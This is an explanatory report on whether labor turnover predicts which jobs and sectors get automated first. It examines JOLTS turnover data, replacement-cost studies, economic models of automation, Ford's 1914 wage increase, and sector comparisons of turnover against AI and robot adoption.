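# Labor turnover as a predictor of where automation arrives first

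## What is labor turnover, and what would it mean for it to predict automation?

Labor turnover is the flow of workers who leave their jobs and need replacing. Some jobs lose and replace most of their workers every year. A common claim is that machines will take over these jobs first because employers are tired of hiring for them. If the claim is right, turnover rates, which governments already publish, roughly predict the order in which robots and artificial intelligence (AI) will take over jobs.

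Robot makers and some employers claim that automation will arrive first in jobs with high turnover. Business Insider's *Robot.com CEO Wants to Automate the Work That Makes People Quit* (2026) describes the bet made by Robot.com, a company that began with delivery robots on college campuses. It expects machines to first take over the dull, repetitive physical work that people keep leaving. Felipe Chavez, its chief executive, said in the June 2026 interview that the company's 20 or so customers hoped for staff who would "not resign after seven months". *Tech leaders argue AI’s real future Is task augmentation, not mass layoffs* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Dave Bozeman, head of the logistics company C.H. Robinson, told a conference the same month that its automation was aimed at entry-level roles with a history of high turnover. Both executives have something to gain from this claim, because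 filling posts that nobody keeps sounds kinder than taking people's jobs. Bozeman made his remark while denying any link to mass layoffs.

Labor turnover is different from a labor shortage, though the two are easy to confuse. In April, Ally Warson, an investor at the venture firm UP.Partners, told Fortune (2026) that "no one wants to do these jobs," which sounds like the argument about turnover. But Warson's evidence was some 600,000 unfilled industrial jobs and Japan's labor shortage.

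### Separations, quits and vacancies

A separation is any departure from a payroll. The US government's labor statisticians at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in their *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, divide separations into quits, layoffs and discharges, and a remainder. Quits are voluntary departures, apart from retirements and moves to another site of the same employer. Layoffs and discharges are departures that the employer starts, including firings for cause and the end of a seasonal job, even if the worker will be back next season. The remainder takes in retirements, deaths, disability and moves between sites. The turnover rate is then

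separations in the period ÷ average employment in the period × 100

and the quit rate is the same sum with only the quits on top.

The turnover rate divides departures by the number of people employed at one time, so it can exceed 100%. If a workplace has 100 posts that are always full, 70 people might stay all year while the other 30 posts, perhaps night shifts that few people want, each lose five people. That makes 30 × 5 = 150 departures and a yearly turnover of 150%, even though most of the people employed in January are still there in December.

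If the same 150 departures were instead spread evenly, every worker would have a one-in-eight chance of leaving each month. Turnover would still be 150%, but only about 20 of the original 100 workers would last the year (0.875 to the twelfth power is 0.20). Two workplaces with the same turnover rate can therefore be quite different for an employer considering a machine. In the first workplace, the hiring trouble is limited to 30 posts, so a robot suited to the other 70 would not reduce it.

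Retention and tenure provide some of the information that a separation rate leaves out. The OECD's *Retaining Talent at All Ages* defines retention as the share of employees who remain for a given period, and tenure as the time a worker has spent with the current employer. In the OECD's pre-pandemic data, accommodation and food services had the shortest average tenure of any broad sector, at about six years. The OECD also uses "labour market turnover" to mean all movements into and out of jobs across the economy, hires as well as departures, so those figures aren't comparable with separation rates.

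The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a vacancy, or job opening, only if there is work for a specific position, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. It counts vacancies on the last business day of each month, so a job that someone leaves on the 3rd and the employer fills on the 20th adds one separation but no vacancy.

### How the US survey counts, and why company figures differ

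The standard US source on turnover is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects employment, openings, hires and separations from a sample of about 21,000 establishments. An establishment is usually a single site, such as one store in a chain. The bureau scales the answers up to match total payroll employment, adds an estimate for businesses too new to be in the sample, and adjusts the result so that hires minus separations stays close to the job growth in a larger payroll survey.

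The US had 7.7 million job openings, 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) gives the rates as 4.6% for openings, 3.4% for hires, 2.1% for quits and 1% for layoffs.

The rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 20. Annual average total separations rates by industry and region* are monthly averages, not yearly totals. The 2025 rate for the whole economy was 3.3% a month, or about 40% a year. For accommodation and food services it was 5.5% a month, or about 66% a year. Sales material for restaurant robots puts turnover at quick-service restaurants above 130%. Both figures could be true, because the official category also includes hotels and sit-down restaurants, and because companies and trade groups count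 turnover in different ways.

A company's own turnover figure and the one JOLTS would record for it can differ widely. When a chain moves a cook from one restaurant to another, the chain has lost nobody, but JOLTS records a separation at the first site and a hire at the second. JOLTS counts agency temps at the agency, not where they work, so a warehouse that covers its Christmas peak with temps can look stable in the survey even though new workers arrive every week. A company may also leave seasonal staff out of its own figure, or report only quits. The survey excludes farm workers, domestic workers and the unincorporated self-employed, according to the bureau's handbook page on concepts, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*.

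The worst gap for the claim about automation is the lack of data by occupation. The claim is about jobs, but the handbook's overview of the *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (JOLTS) lists breakdowns only by industry, region, ownership and size of establishment. For example, JOLTS has a figure for the industry that employs fry cooks, which also includes managers and bookkeepers, but no separate figure for fry cooks.

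The share of employers answering the survey fell from 68% in April 2014 to about 33% a decade later, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. The annual revision published with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) lowered openings for September 2025 by 489,000, or 6%, but changed no month's separations in 2025 by more than 109,000, about 2%. Separations therefore look more reliable than openings, although a revision would not reveal bias from employers who never reply.

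### Turnover without hiring difficulty, and the reverse

Hiring difficulty is an employer's trouble filling vacancies. One can measure it by counting unfilled posts, by timing how long posts take to fill, or by asking employers. It often accompanies turnover, but not always. In January 2026, by the bureau's figures, construction had a higher monthly separation rate than health care and social assistance (3.9% against 2.6%) but a lower openings rate (2.7% against 5.6%).

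Dividing openings by the month's hires gives a rough estimate of how long a post stays open, though some hires never pass through a vacancy that meets the bureau's definition. Construction had 231,000 openings and 349,000 hires, or about 20 days. Health care had 1.41 million openings and 747,000 hires, or nearly two months. Construction employers have a lot of hiring to do and can do it. If being "tired of hiring" means being tired of the paperwork and training, builders have more reason than hospitals to want a machine, but hospitals have more reason if it means being tired of not finding anyone.

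Labor scarcity, a shortage of available workers at the going wage, is also distinct from turnover. A town can run short of nurses even if none of its nurses resign. A sandwich shop beside a university can lose its whole staff every term and still have plenty of applicants. Japan's shortage, which Warson cited, comes with an aging population, and other countries are aging too. The OECD expects people aged 20 to 64 to fall from 58% of the population in its member countries in 2021 to 53% in 2060, a decline that doesn't depend on whether workers stay in their jobs.

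Employer surveys don't clearly distinguish a scarcity of workers from difficulty in hiring them. In one survey cited by the OECD, the share of employers reporting talent shortages rose from 35% in 2013 to 55% in 2019 and 75% in 2022. Some of those employers faced a real lack of workers, and others may have been offering too little.

Total turnover also combines quits and layoffs, which are opposite situations. US separations barely changed between 2024 and 2025, falling by 251,000 to 62.8 million, but quits fell by 1.3 million and layoffs rose by 1.2 million. An employer who is laying people off does not have the burden of replacing them, so the usual reasoning behind the claim applies to quits and to firings that leave a job to fill.

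### What counts as automation, and as adoption

Automation means that a machine or program does a task that a worker did before. Assistance means that it helps a worker who still does the task. C.H. Robinson's software for quoting freight prices shows how the two get mixed up. Employees used to spend up to 20 minutes on a quote and answered only 60% of requests, according to Bozeman, and an AI agent now handles all of them in about 30 seconds each. This is fairly complete automation of the quoting task, though Herrera reports it under the heading of "task augmentation", which sounds like assistance. The software replaced no one on the 40% of requests that used to go unanswered. It is harder to say whether the job has been automated, since Bozeman expects that the company will still have people to deal with customers and solve their problems.

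Automating one task can also create another. When Robot.com's delivery business grew, restaurant staff began walking outside to load the robots, and some restaurants had to retrain workers or hire more.

Adoption means use in ordinary operations, which excludes pilots and announcements. Robot.com told Business Insider that it had more than 500 working robots, around 400 of them for delivery. The company's summary of the interview, *Robot.com's CEO on automating the work that makes people quit* (2026), reports fewer than 40 units of its newer humanoid, which is meant for packing orders and unloading boxes, with roughly a dozen customers. A survey of whether firms use robots at all could count each of those customers as an adopter. A count of robots per thousand workers would barely change, and a measure of the share of work done by machines might show nothing yet. "First" is also ambiguous,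 since the industry that installs the first machine need not be the one where half the employers have one soonest.

### Three versions of the claim

"High-turnover jobs will be automated first" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In the sector version, industries with high turnover adopt automation before those with low turnover. Most people seem to have this version in mind, and it is the easiest to check because turnover and robot use are both reported by industry. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because industries such as restaurants and car plants differ in wages, site size, product uniformity and many other ways besides turnover.

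The firm version is the claim that, of two warehouse operators doing similar work, the one that loses more workers automates sooner. Comparing similar firms removes many of the differences between industries, but it requires data on individual firms, which the published JOLTS tables don't provide. The firm version could be true even if the sector version is false. Suppose restaurants had three times the turnover of car plants but a tiny fraction of the robots. The restaurant chain that loses the most cooks might still be the first chain to buy a robot fryer.

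In the timing version of the claim, the same employer adopts more automation when its turnover rises. The US separations rate was 3.9% a month in 2021 and 2022 and 3.3% in 2024 and 2025. If nothing else had changed, we would therefore expect more adoption in the earlier years than in the later ones. But much else changed, above all the quality of the available AI, so a fair test has to compare places where turnover changed differently while the same technology was for sale.

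### Predictor and cause

Any of the three could be true without turnover causing anything, because a predictor only has to help in guessing what comes next. Turnover would be a cause only if changing it would change what comes next.

Chavez's own account suggests that turnover may predict automation without causing it. Repetitive manual work is exhausting and boring, so people leave it. It also tends to be the work a robot can manage; Chavez's rule of thumb is that the company can probably automate a job that takes two fingers. If this explanation is complete, repetition causes both the quitting and the automation. The distinction matters if an employer raises pay and quits fall by half. This weakens the case for a machine if turnover was the cause, at least as far as hiring costs go. But if the cause was repetition, the work is as easy to automate as before, and the higher wage makes the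 machine more attractive.

Automation can also cause turnover. Workers may leave early if they hear that machines are coming, and dismissals after the machines are installed count as separations. Researchers who measure turnover and robots in the same year could mistake the effect for the cause, so they need a turnover figure from before the robots were purchased.

A forecaster can use turnover to predict automation even if turnover doesn't cause it, as long as whatever links the two stays in place. But a government that hopes to slow automation by making jobs easier to stay in needs turnover to be a cause. Even the forecaster should look for more than a correlation, because turnover may add very little for someone who already knows how repetitive a job is, what it pays and whether a machine can do it. The important test is whether turnover still predicts which jobs are automated earlier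 among jobs that are alike in those respects.

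## Why would turnover push an employer to automate, and why might it do the opposite?

Replacing workers costs money, and a machine doesn't resign. How far that should push an employer toward the machine is a matter of arithmetic. An employer who simply wants the cheaper option will automate a post if

wage + (separations per post × cost of each replacement) + losses from empty posts > yearly cost of the machine

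All amounts are per year. The wage includes benefits and payroll taxes. The machine's cost includes repairs, power, the time of whoever looks after it, and a yearly share of the price of buying and installing it. The rule assumes the machine does exactly the work of one post.

Suppose a job pays $40,000 and each replacement costs $3,000, ignoring the cost of empty posts. At a turnover of 30% a year, the employer spends 0.3 × $3,000 = $900 per post on replacements. At 100%, it spends $3,000. Turnover has more than tripled, but the total cost of labor per post has risen only about 5%, from $40,900 to $43,000. A machine costing $42,000 a year would be worth buying at the higher turnover but not at the lower. Turnover therefore changes the decision only if the machine's annual cost falls between those two totals, and a 5% pay raise would strengthen the case for the machine about as much. If machines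 get cheaper every year, they become worth buying sooner for the employer with high turnover, but how much sooner depends on how fast prices fall.

Empty posts add to the cost of each departure. Suppose an empty post costs the employer $50 a day in lost business, after subtracting the wage it saves. If the post stays open for 20 days, each departure costs another $1,000, and the cost gap between the two turnover rates grows from $2,100 to $2,800. If it stays open for two months, the gap doubles to $4,200. An employer who loses people constantly but refills the posts within days may therefore have less reason to automate than one who loses few people and can't replace them.

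### What it costs to replace a worker

The result depends heavily on the $3,000 replacement cost. *Employee Replacement Costs* (Dube, Freeman and Reich, 2010) uses a survey of 1,080 California workplaces in 2003 and 652 in 2008. Employers reported what it cost to replace a worker, including separation, recruitment, screening and learning on the job. The average was about $4,000, with about $2,000 for manual workers and $7,000 for professionals and managers. Prices have risen by half or more since then, so $3,000 is a reasonable figure for a manual job today. But the answers varied enormously, and employers are partly guessing when they put a price on a new hire's slow first weeks.

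Jobs with high turnover also tend to be cheap to refill, which weakens the incentive to automate them. Replacing a supermarket store manager in 2000 cost $34,735, or 47% of a year's pay, according to a table of studies from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2020), a research and grantmaking organization. The center's *Improving U.S. labor standards and the quality of jobs* gives $736 as the direct cost of replacing a nonunion cashier, or $1,550 after adding indirect costs such as paperwork errors and lost customers. Replacing 20 cashiers would cost less than replacing one store manager. Low replacement costs probably keep turnover high, because an employer has little reason to spend money on keeping people it can replace for $1,550.

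Some estimates are much higher. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that argues for workplace policies to reduce turnover, reviewed 30 case studies and found that replacing a worker who earned $75,000 or less mostly cost between 10% and 30% of a year's pay. Employers who go to the trouble of a case study may have worse problems than most, but the range makes a real difference to the example:

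| Cost of each replacement | Yearly cost per post at 30% turnover | At 100% turnover | Difference as a share of a $40,000 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $600 | $2,000 | 3.5% |
| $3,000 | $900 | $3,000 | 5% |
| $8,000 | $2,400 | $8,000 | 14% |
| $12,000 | $3,600 | $12,000 | 21% |

Sales records are better evidence than employers' guesses. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *How Costly Is Turnover?*, followed the daily sales of small retail teams whose members had to give notice before leaving. They counted the effects of short staffing, training newcomers, colleagues' time spent recruiting, and lower morale once the team knew someone was leaving. Even so, 10% higher turnover cost only about as much as a 0.6% pay raise. If the cost is proportional to turnover, all of these teams' turnover cost about 6% of their wages, which is close to the 7.5% in the example, where turnover is 100%.

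The cost of turnover may not rise in proportion to the turnover rate, however. In *Labour Turnover and Labour Productivity in a Retail Organization*, Siebert, Zubanov and colleagues (2006) studied 347 shops of a British clothing chain and found that productivity was highest when about 20% of staff left and arrived each year. Some of the people who left were presumably bad at the job or unhappy in it. An extra departure from a shop below that rate therefore gives the employer no reason to automate.

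### Automating a post when it falls vacant

The cost rule leaves out timing. An employer may find it easier to automate a post just after someone has left it, because there is nobody to dismiss. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) models that choice in the US economy. The model was built to explain why unemployment swings so much more than wages do, but it also shows how turnover could affect automation.

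In the model, an employer whose vacancy went unfilled last quarter draws a one-time cost of automating the post at random. The draw stands for the fact that some posts are easy to automate and others aren't. The employer automates if

cost drawn < Jᵃ − Jᵛ

where Jᵃ is the value of an automated post, meaning the profit the employer expects from it over time, and Jᵛ is the value of the vacancy. If the draw is higher than this threshold, the employer advertises for a worker instead. With discounting left out, the values of a vacancy and of a filled job (Jᵉ) are

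Jᵛ = q × Jᵉ + (1 − q) × value of an empty post next quarter − cost of recruiting

Jᵉ = output − wage + (1 − δ) × value of a filled post next quarter + δ × value of an empty post next quarter

Here q is the chance of filling the vacancy this quarter, and δ is the chance that the worker has left by the next quarter.

These equations determine how the threshold changes if δ rises or q falls while wages and prices stay the same, though Leduc and Liu don't work this out. Suppose an automated post is worth $50,000 and a vacancy $20,000, so the employer automates if the cost it draws is below $30,000. Next quarter, a filled post will be worth $30,000 and an empty one $20,000, and the chance of filling the vacancy is 80%.

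- **More separations.** If the chance of losing the worker rises from 10% to 30% a quarter, the employer has to expect the empty post 20 percentage points more often. A filled job is then worth $2,000 less. The vacancy has an 80% chance of becoming a filled job, so it loses $1,600 in value, and the threshold rises to $31,600.
- **Slower hiring.** If the chance of filling the vacancy drops from 80% to 60%, the employer again faces an extra 20% chance of having $20,000 instead of $30,000. The vacancy loses $2,000, and the threshold rises to $32,000.

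An employer who drew a cost of $31,000 would have advertised the post before either change but would automate it afterward. These are only the first-round effects, because next quarter's values would fall too, which would raise the threshold further.

Separations can also increase automation by creating vacancies. In the version of the model that Leduc and Liu fitted to US data, employers fill 71% of vacancies within a quarter and automate about a tenth of the rest, or roughly 3% of all vacancies. With the same threshold, twice as many vacancies would mean twice as many automated posts. But this follows directly from the assumption that employers automate only empty posts. Leduc and Liu's (2023) *Online Appendix* has a variant in which employers automate filled jobs instead, and the threshold becomes Jᵃ − Jᵉ. More separations still raise the threshold, since they make a filled job worth less.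 Slower hiring matters less in this variant, because the employer has to hire only if the current worker leaves.

The effect can reverse once wages and prices adjust. When Leduc and Liu simulated a rise in separations across the whole economy, the probability that an employer would automate a given vacancy fell. The vacancy lost value, as in the example, but the automated post must have lost more, probably because the model's economy needs both machine-made and worker-made goods, so machine output sells for less when fewer people are at work. The fixed-wage example is the better guide for a single restaurant chain, whose turnover doesn't affect national prices. It may be less reliable for a nationwide wave of quits, but the simulation isn't a close match for that either, because its separated workers become unemployed, while many people who quit go straight to another job.

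### Workers are easier to add and remove than machines

Turnover reflects how quickly workers can come and go, which employers sometimes value. *Automation and the Future of Work* (Fornino and Manera, 2020) models robots and workers as perfect substitutes, with robots cheaper for the same output. In the model, employers replace roughly all their workers if demand is steady or if they can add and remove robots at no extra cost. But if demand is uncertain and robots are costly to install and remove, employers keep some workers, as long as they can hire and fire them quickly.

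Suppose a warehouse needs 60 packers all year and 100 during a three-month peak. A robot that does one packer's work costs $30,000 a year whether or not it is running, while a worker costs $40,000 a year but only while employed. Robots are cheaper for the 60 year-round jobs. For the other 40, a worker costs $10,000 for the three months, compared with $30,000 for a robot. The cheapest plan is to buy 60 robots and hire 40 people for each peak. Those 40 jobs will have very high turnover, yet they will be the last to be automated.

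Installation is a large part of why robots are inflexible. Fornino and Manera reproduce estimates that a spot-welding robot in a US car plant in 2014 cost about $33,000, while the full working system cost roughly $133,000. Most of the difference went on engineering and equipment such as safety barriers, much of which would be useless elsewhere. They also cite Tesla, which tried to increase production of its Model 3 car through heavy automation and ended up hiring thousands of workers to clear its backlog.

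High turnover makes it easier for an employer to shrink its workforce by not replacing people who leave. At a turnover of 100% a year, spread evenly, an employer that stops hiring will be 23% smaller after three months without dismissing anyone. At 30%, it will be only 7% smaller. The employer with higher turnover therefore has less to fear from a slump and less reason to commit to machines to avoid layoffs. But quits provide poor flexibility because the employer doesn't choose when they happen. If a packer resigns in the first week of the peak season, for example, the case for a robot is stronger.

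Fornino and Manera's model is also consistent with the cost rule on one point. When it includes hiring and firing costs, workers lose some of their advantage and employers replace more of them in the long run. If robots get cheaper gradually, employers may buy them early to spread out the cost of adjusting their workforce. So expensive turnover pushes employers toward machines, while cheap turnover can be a reason to keep using people.

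### Paying people to stay

Employers can also respond to turnover by making the job worth keeping. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) reconstructs the famous case of the Ford Motor Company from company archives and earlier histories. In 1913 Ford had to hire 50,448 men to keep an average of 13,623 at work, a turnover of 370%. Most of those who left never formally resigned, and in March of that year 71% of departures were men who had missed five days in a row without an excuse. But Ford had no trouble finding replacements, as the line of applicants outside the plant was long enough to attract sightseers.

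Ford first tried to reduce turnover in October 1913 by raising wages 15% and ending foremen's power to fire people at will. Turnover dropped that month but seems to have climbed again by the end of the year. In January 1914 the company raised minimum pay from about $2.34 to $5 a day for workers who qualified, and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. Turnover fell to 54% that year and 16% the next. A recession around Detroit may explain up to half of the fall in 1914, since people are less likely to quit when other jobs are scarce.

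Raff and Summers checked whether lower turnover could have paid for the raise, using almost the same cost rule as above:

C = w + (i + q)T

C is the full cost of a worker, w the wage, i the interest rate, q the turnover rate and T the cost of training a replacement. The paper sets T at $30, a week's pay at the new rate, and treats this as accurate or generous. On that assumption, the fall in turnover saved about 16 cents per worker per day, roughly 6% of what the raise cost. The paper's most favorable figures put the saving at 19%. At a week's pay per departure, turnover of 370% costs less than four weeks' pay per post each year, or about 7% of the wage bill.

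So if the raise paid for itself, it did so mostly in other ways. The share of workers absent on a given day fell from 10% to 2.5% between October 1913 and October 1914. A foreman recalled that managers wanted twice the work for twice the wages and sped up the lines. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40% to 70%, although Ford was changing its production methods at the same time. An efficiency wage is one that an employer sets higher than it needs to because doing so raises profits. Raff and Summers thought the Ford case supported this idea, but Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, found several versions of it implausible as an explanation.

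A raise like Ford's can make automation more or less attractive. In the earlier example with 100% turnover, a raise that halves turnover saves $1,500 per post. If the raise costs less than that, labor becomes cheaper and the employer has less reason to automate. A raise that costs more makes labor more expensive despite the fewer resignations, which strengthens the case for the machine unless people also work harder or more carefully.

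Carelessness can be expensive. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2020) traced nearly 50 million mobile devices back to the assembly line in China that made them and the week they were made, then counted how many needed repair or replacement over the next four years or more. The 44 lines in the data lost an average of 5.1% of their workers each week. According to Farrag-Thibault's *The hidden cost of employee turnover*, the plant's yearly turnover was 300% to 400%, about the same as Ford's in 1913.

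High turnover and phone failures could rise together because something else caused both in the same week. To isolate the effect of turnover, Moon and colleagues used the fact that workers tended to wait for their monthly pay before quitting. Devices made in the week after payday were 10.2% more likely to fail than those made in the week before. After allowing for workload, component quality and the plant's growing experience, they estimated that each percentage point of weekly turnover raised failures by 0.74% to 0.79%. This assumes that payday affected quality only through quits and not, for example, by distracting the workers who stayed. The effect appeared even though the tasks were standardized and every device had passed strict tests. In the version published in 2022, Moon and colleagues put the associated costs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

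If losses are that large, the rule's replacement cost is much too low. But they give a company a reason to automate only if that company bears them. In this case a contract manufacturer employed the workers, while the company that sold the devices ran the warranty program. Unless their contract passed the repair bills on to the manufacturer, it had little reason to count them when deciding whether to buy a robot. Moon and colleagues recommend better pay and conditions. Moon told Farrag-Thibault that replacing a worker with an equally experienced one still disrupts a line, because the person who left knew how to work with the neighboring stations.

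### Work that is easy to leave and easy to automate

Even if employers ignored replacement costs, simple, standardized and closely timed work may be both easy to automate and easy to quit, as Felipe Chavez's account of Robot.com's business suggested.

Ford's plant shows how one change could push an employer both toward and away from automation. In 1910 about two-thirds of its workers were foremen or skilled mechanics. Over the next few years the company broke their work into small operations and brought in machines that each did a single thing. An engineering student who worked there some years later reported that most jobs took five to ten minutes to master. One laborer said that if he kept putting on "Nut No. 86" for another 86 days he would end up in an asylum. *Ford's Five-Dollar Day*, an account from The Henry Ford museum, reports that many workers who had taken pride in their craft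 quit because they were bored. Boredom can't fully explain the turnover, since rates of 200% were common elsewhere in Detroit, where carmakers still used the older methods. But a job made up of a few identical motions is also easier to automate, while such short training means each departure costs the employer less, which weakens the reason to automate.

Suppose two jobs each pay $40,000 a year. Packing identical boxes has 100% turnover, a replacement costs $3,000, and a machine would cost $35,000 a year. Repairing old furniture has 30% turnover, a replacement costs $7,000, and a machine would cost $90,000 a year. The employer automates the packing and keeps the repairers, which fits the claim that automation arrives first where turnover is high. But turnover costs only $900 a year more per post in packing than in repairs, while the machines differ by $55,000 a year. Even if turnover among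 the packers fell to 30%, the employer would still automate their jobs.

Low pay makes workers more likely to leave, but it also makes a machine harder to justify. A job can have high turnover because it is monotonous or because it pays badly, and only monotony is a reason to expect early automation. Leduc and Liu use a McKinsey measure of how much of each industry's work could technically be automated. Hotels and restaurants score above 0.6, as do manufacturing and transportation and warehousing, while education scores about 0.3. Hotels and restaurants also have some of the highest turnover in the economy, so if only monotony mattered, they should be among the first to automate, but they pay some of the lowest wages.

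Moon and colleagues used paydays to observe quits rising and falling while the work stayed the same. To show that turnover causes automation, researchers would need a similar factor that changes quit rates but is unrelated to the job.

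## Do the sectors with the most turnover use the most robots and AI?

In the US, sectors with more turnover tend to use less AI. Information and finance lose relatively few workers and have some of the highest rates of AI use, while hotels and restaurants lose the most workers and have some of the lowest. Turnover barely predicts how a sector ranks in robot use.

### Twelve sectors compared

The AI figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any business function. CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* gives the summer 2026 rates for the five sectors above 20%. The May 2026 retail rate comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rates for wholesale and for accommodation and food are a few months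 older, from when the national rate was about 18%.

The table gives only rough positions for the other four sectors. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which also covers the national data, puts education among the four leading sectors, manufacturing in the lower half, and transportation and construction among the lagging sectors. The separation and quit rates are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly averages for 2025. Sectors share a rank if they tie or if the data are too rough to separate them.

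| Sector | Separations, % a month | Quits, % a month | Businesses using AI, % | Turnover rank | AI rank | Robot rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and food services | 5.5 | 4.2 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| Professional and business services | 4.6 | 2.3 | 38 (professional part only) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Construction | 4.0 | 1.8 | low | 3.5 | 11 | 8 |
| Transportation, warehousing and utilities | 4.0 | 2.2 | low | 3.5 | 11 | 2.5 |
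| Retail | 3.8 | 2.6 | 14 | 5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Health care and social assistance | 2.9 | 2.0 | 25 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Information | 2.8 | 1.3 | 44 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Real estate | 2.6 | 1.6 | 29 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Manufacturing | 2.4 | 1.4 | lower half | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Wholesale | 2.3 | 1.4 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Private education | 2.2 | 1.4 | high | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Finance and insurance | 2.1 | 1.3 | 36 | 12 | 3 | 8 |

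A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With ties, the formula is

ρ = (A + B − D) ÷ (2 × √(A × B))

D is the sum of the squared differences between each sector's two ranks. A and B measure how spread out each set of ranks is, as the sum of squared distances from the average rank, 6.5. For turnover and AI use, accommodation and food services contribute (1 − 11)² = 100 to D and finance contributes (12 − 3)² = 81. All 12 sectors together give D = 401.5, with A = 142.5 and B = 139, so

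ρ = (142.5 + 139 − 401.5) ÷ (2 × √(142.5 × 139)) = −0.43

If the claim were right, this number would be positive. Ranking the sectors by quits instead of all separations gives −0.52. Using the bureau's separation rates for July 2026, the latest in this report with this much detail, gives −0.51.

### How much twelve sectors can prove

If turnover and AI use were unrelated, a sample of 12 sectors would still show a correlation of at least 0.43, positive or negative, about one time in six. A rough 95% range for the true correlation is −0.8 to +0.2. A strong positive relationship therefore looks unlikely, but the data can't establish that high turnover goes with low AI use.

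The result also depends heavily on one sector. Professional and business services rank second on both measures, so they are the best example for the claim. But their turnover figure covers law firms and engineers together with temp agencies, cleaning companies and security firms, while their AI figure covers only the professional side. Layoffs and discharges made up 44% of the sector's separations in 2025, compared with 26% in finance, probably in large part because temps' assignments keep ending. The sector's high turnover may therefore come from one group of companies and its high AI use from another. Without this sector, the correlation across the other 11 is −0.72, and one that strong would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

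Hiring difficulty tracks AI use a little better than turnover does. Ranking the 12 sectors by their 2025 job openings rate gives a correlation with AI use of +0.23, which is positive, as expected, but too weak to mean much. Openings also change quickly. Finance and insurance gained 162,000 in October 2026 alone, according to Irwin.

Another problem is that the survey measures use of AI, which is mostly assistance, while the claim is about automation. In the national data reported by North Carolina's commerce department, about 10% of the businesses using AI had replaced an employee's task with it in the previous six months. Only 18% of businesses used AI at the time, so fewer than 2% of all businesses had done this. A sector could therefore lead in AI use without leading in automation. The businesses that answer the survey may also differ from those that don't. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*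 (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses from November 2025 to early 2026, a response rate of around 10%.

### Why low-turnover offices took up AI first

Finance and insurance had a quit rate of 1.3% a month in 2025, less than a third of the rate in accommodation and food services. Yet finance and insurance businesses were more than four times as likely as accommodation and food businesses to use AI. In the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, 77% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI by summer 2026, according to CRE Daily.

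The obvious explanation is that today's AI is good at office work, and a bank has much more of that work than a restaurant does. Among businesses whose staff used generative AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 85% used it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analyzing documents. Company size also matters, but AI use differs far less between large and small businesses than between the information sector and restaurants. A chart by the programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that about 41% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI in fall 2026, compared with 21% to 28% of those with fewer than 100.

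Office AI is also so cheap that turnover hardly affects whether it is worth buying. If a subscription costs $300 a year and an employee costs the company $50 an hour, the subscription pays for itself by saving six hours a year, whether the employee stays for ten months or ten years. The cost rule for replacing a worker with a machine doesn't apply, because the company still employs the worker. Two-thirds of the businesses using AI in Bonney and colleagues' data used it only to help with tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs.

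The pattern is similar in the UK, where the Office for National Statistics found that among businesses with at least ten employees, 58% in information and communication used AI, but only 13% in construction did. US construction loses workers nearly twice as fast as finance yet is far behind it in AI use, which suggests that the type of work matters more than turnover.

### Robots went to factories with stable workforces

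Robot use is a better test of automation than AI use, since a welding robot usually does what a welder would otherwise do. But robot statistics rarely use the same sectors as turnover statistics, so the table has only three levels of robot use.

Manufacturing ranks first in robot use. *The Robots Nobody Bought* describes a survey that found robots at 8.3% of manufacturing firms, well above the rate for the whole economy. Retail ties for second with transportation and warehousing. The AEI, a Washington think tank, lists non-store retailers, mostly online sellers, as the second-largest US buyers of robotics at $1.5 billion, behind makers of cars and car parts at $2 billion. Transportation and warehousing ranks second because moving goods is the leading use of robots outside factories. The other nine sectors tie for last.

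With these ranks, B = 82.5 and D = 210.5, while A is still 142.5. The correlation is

(142.5 + 82.5 − 210.5) ÷ (2 × √(142.5 × 82.5)) = 0.07

Separating out only manufacturing and leaving the other 11 sectors tied gives −0.22. Neither figure differs meaningfully from zero. A survey with a robot rate for every sector might produce a different number, but the sector with the most robots would still have the fourth-lowest turnover of the 12.

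Other automation follows the same pattern. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses the Annual Business Survey, in which the Census Bureau asked more than 300,000 US firms about five technologies, including AI and robotics. Between 2016 and 2018, 52% of manufacturing workers were at firms that used at least one of the technologies for automation, compared with 28% in the rest of the economy, according to the Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023). These percentages are upper limits on how many workers the technology could affect, because they include everyone at a firm even if it has only one machine.

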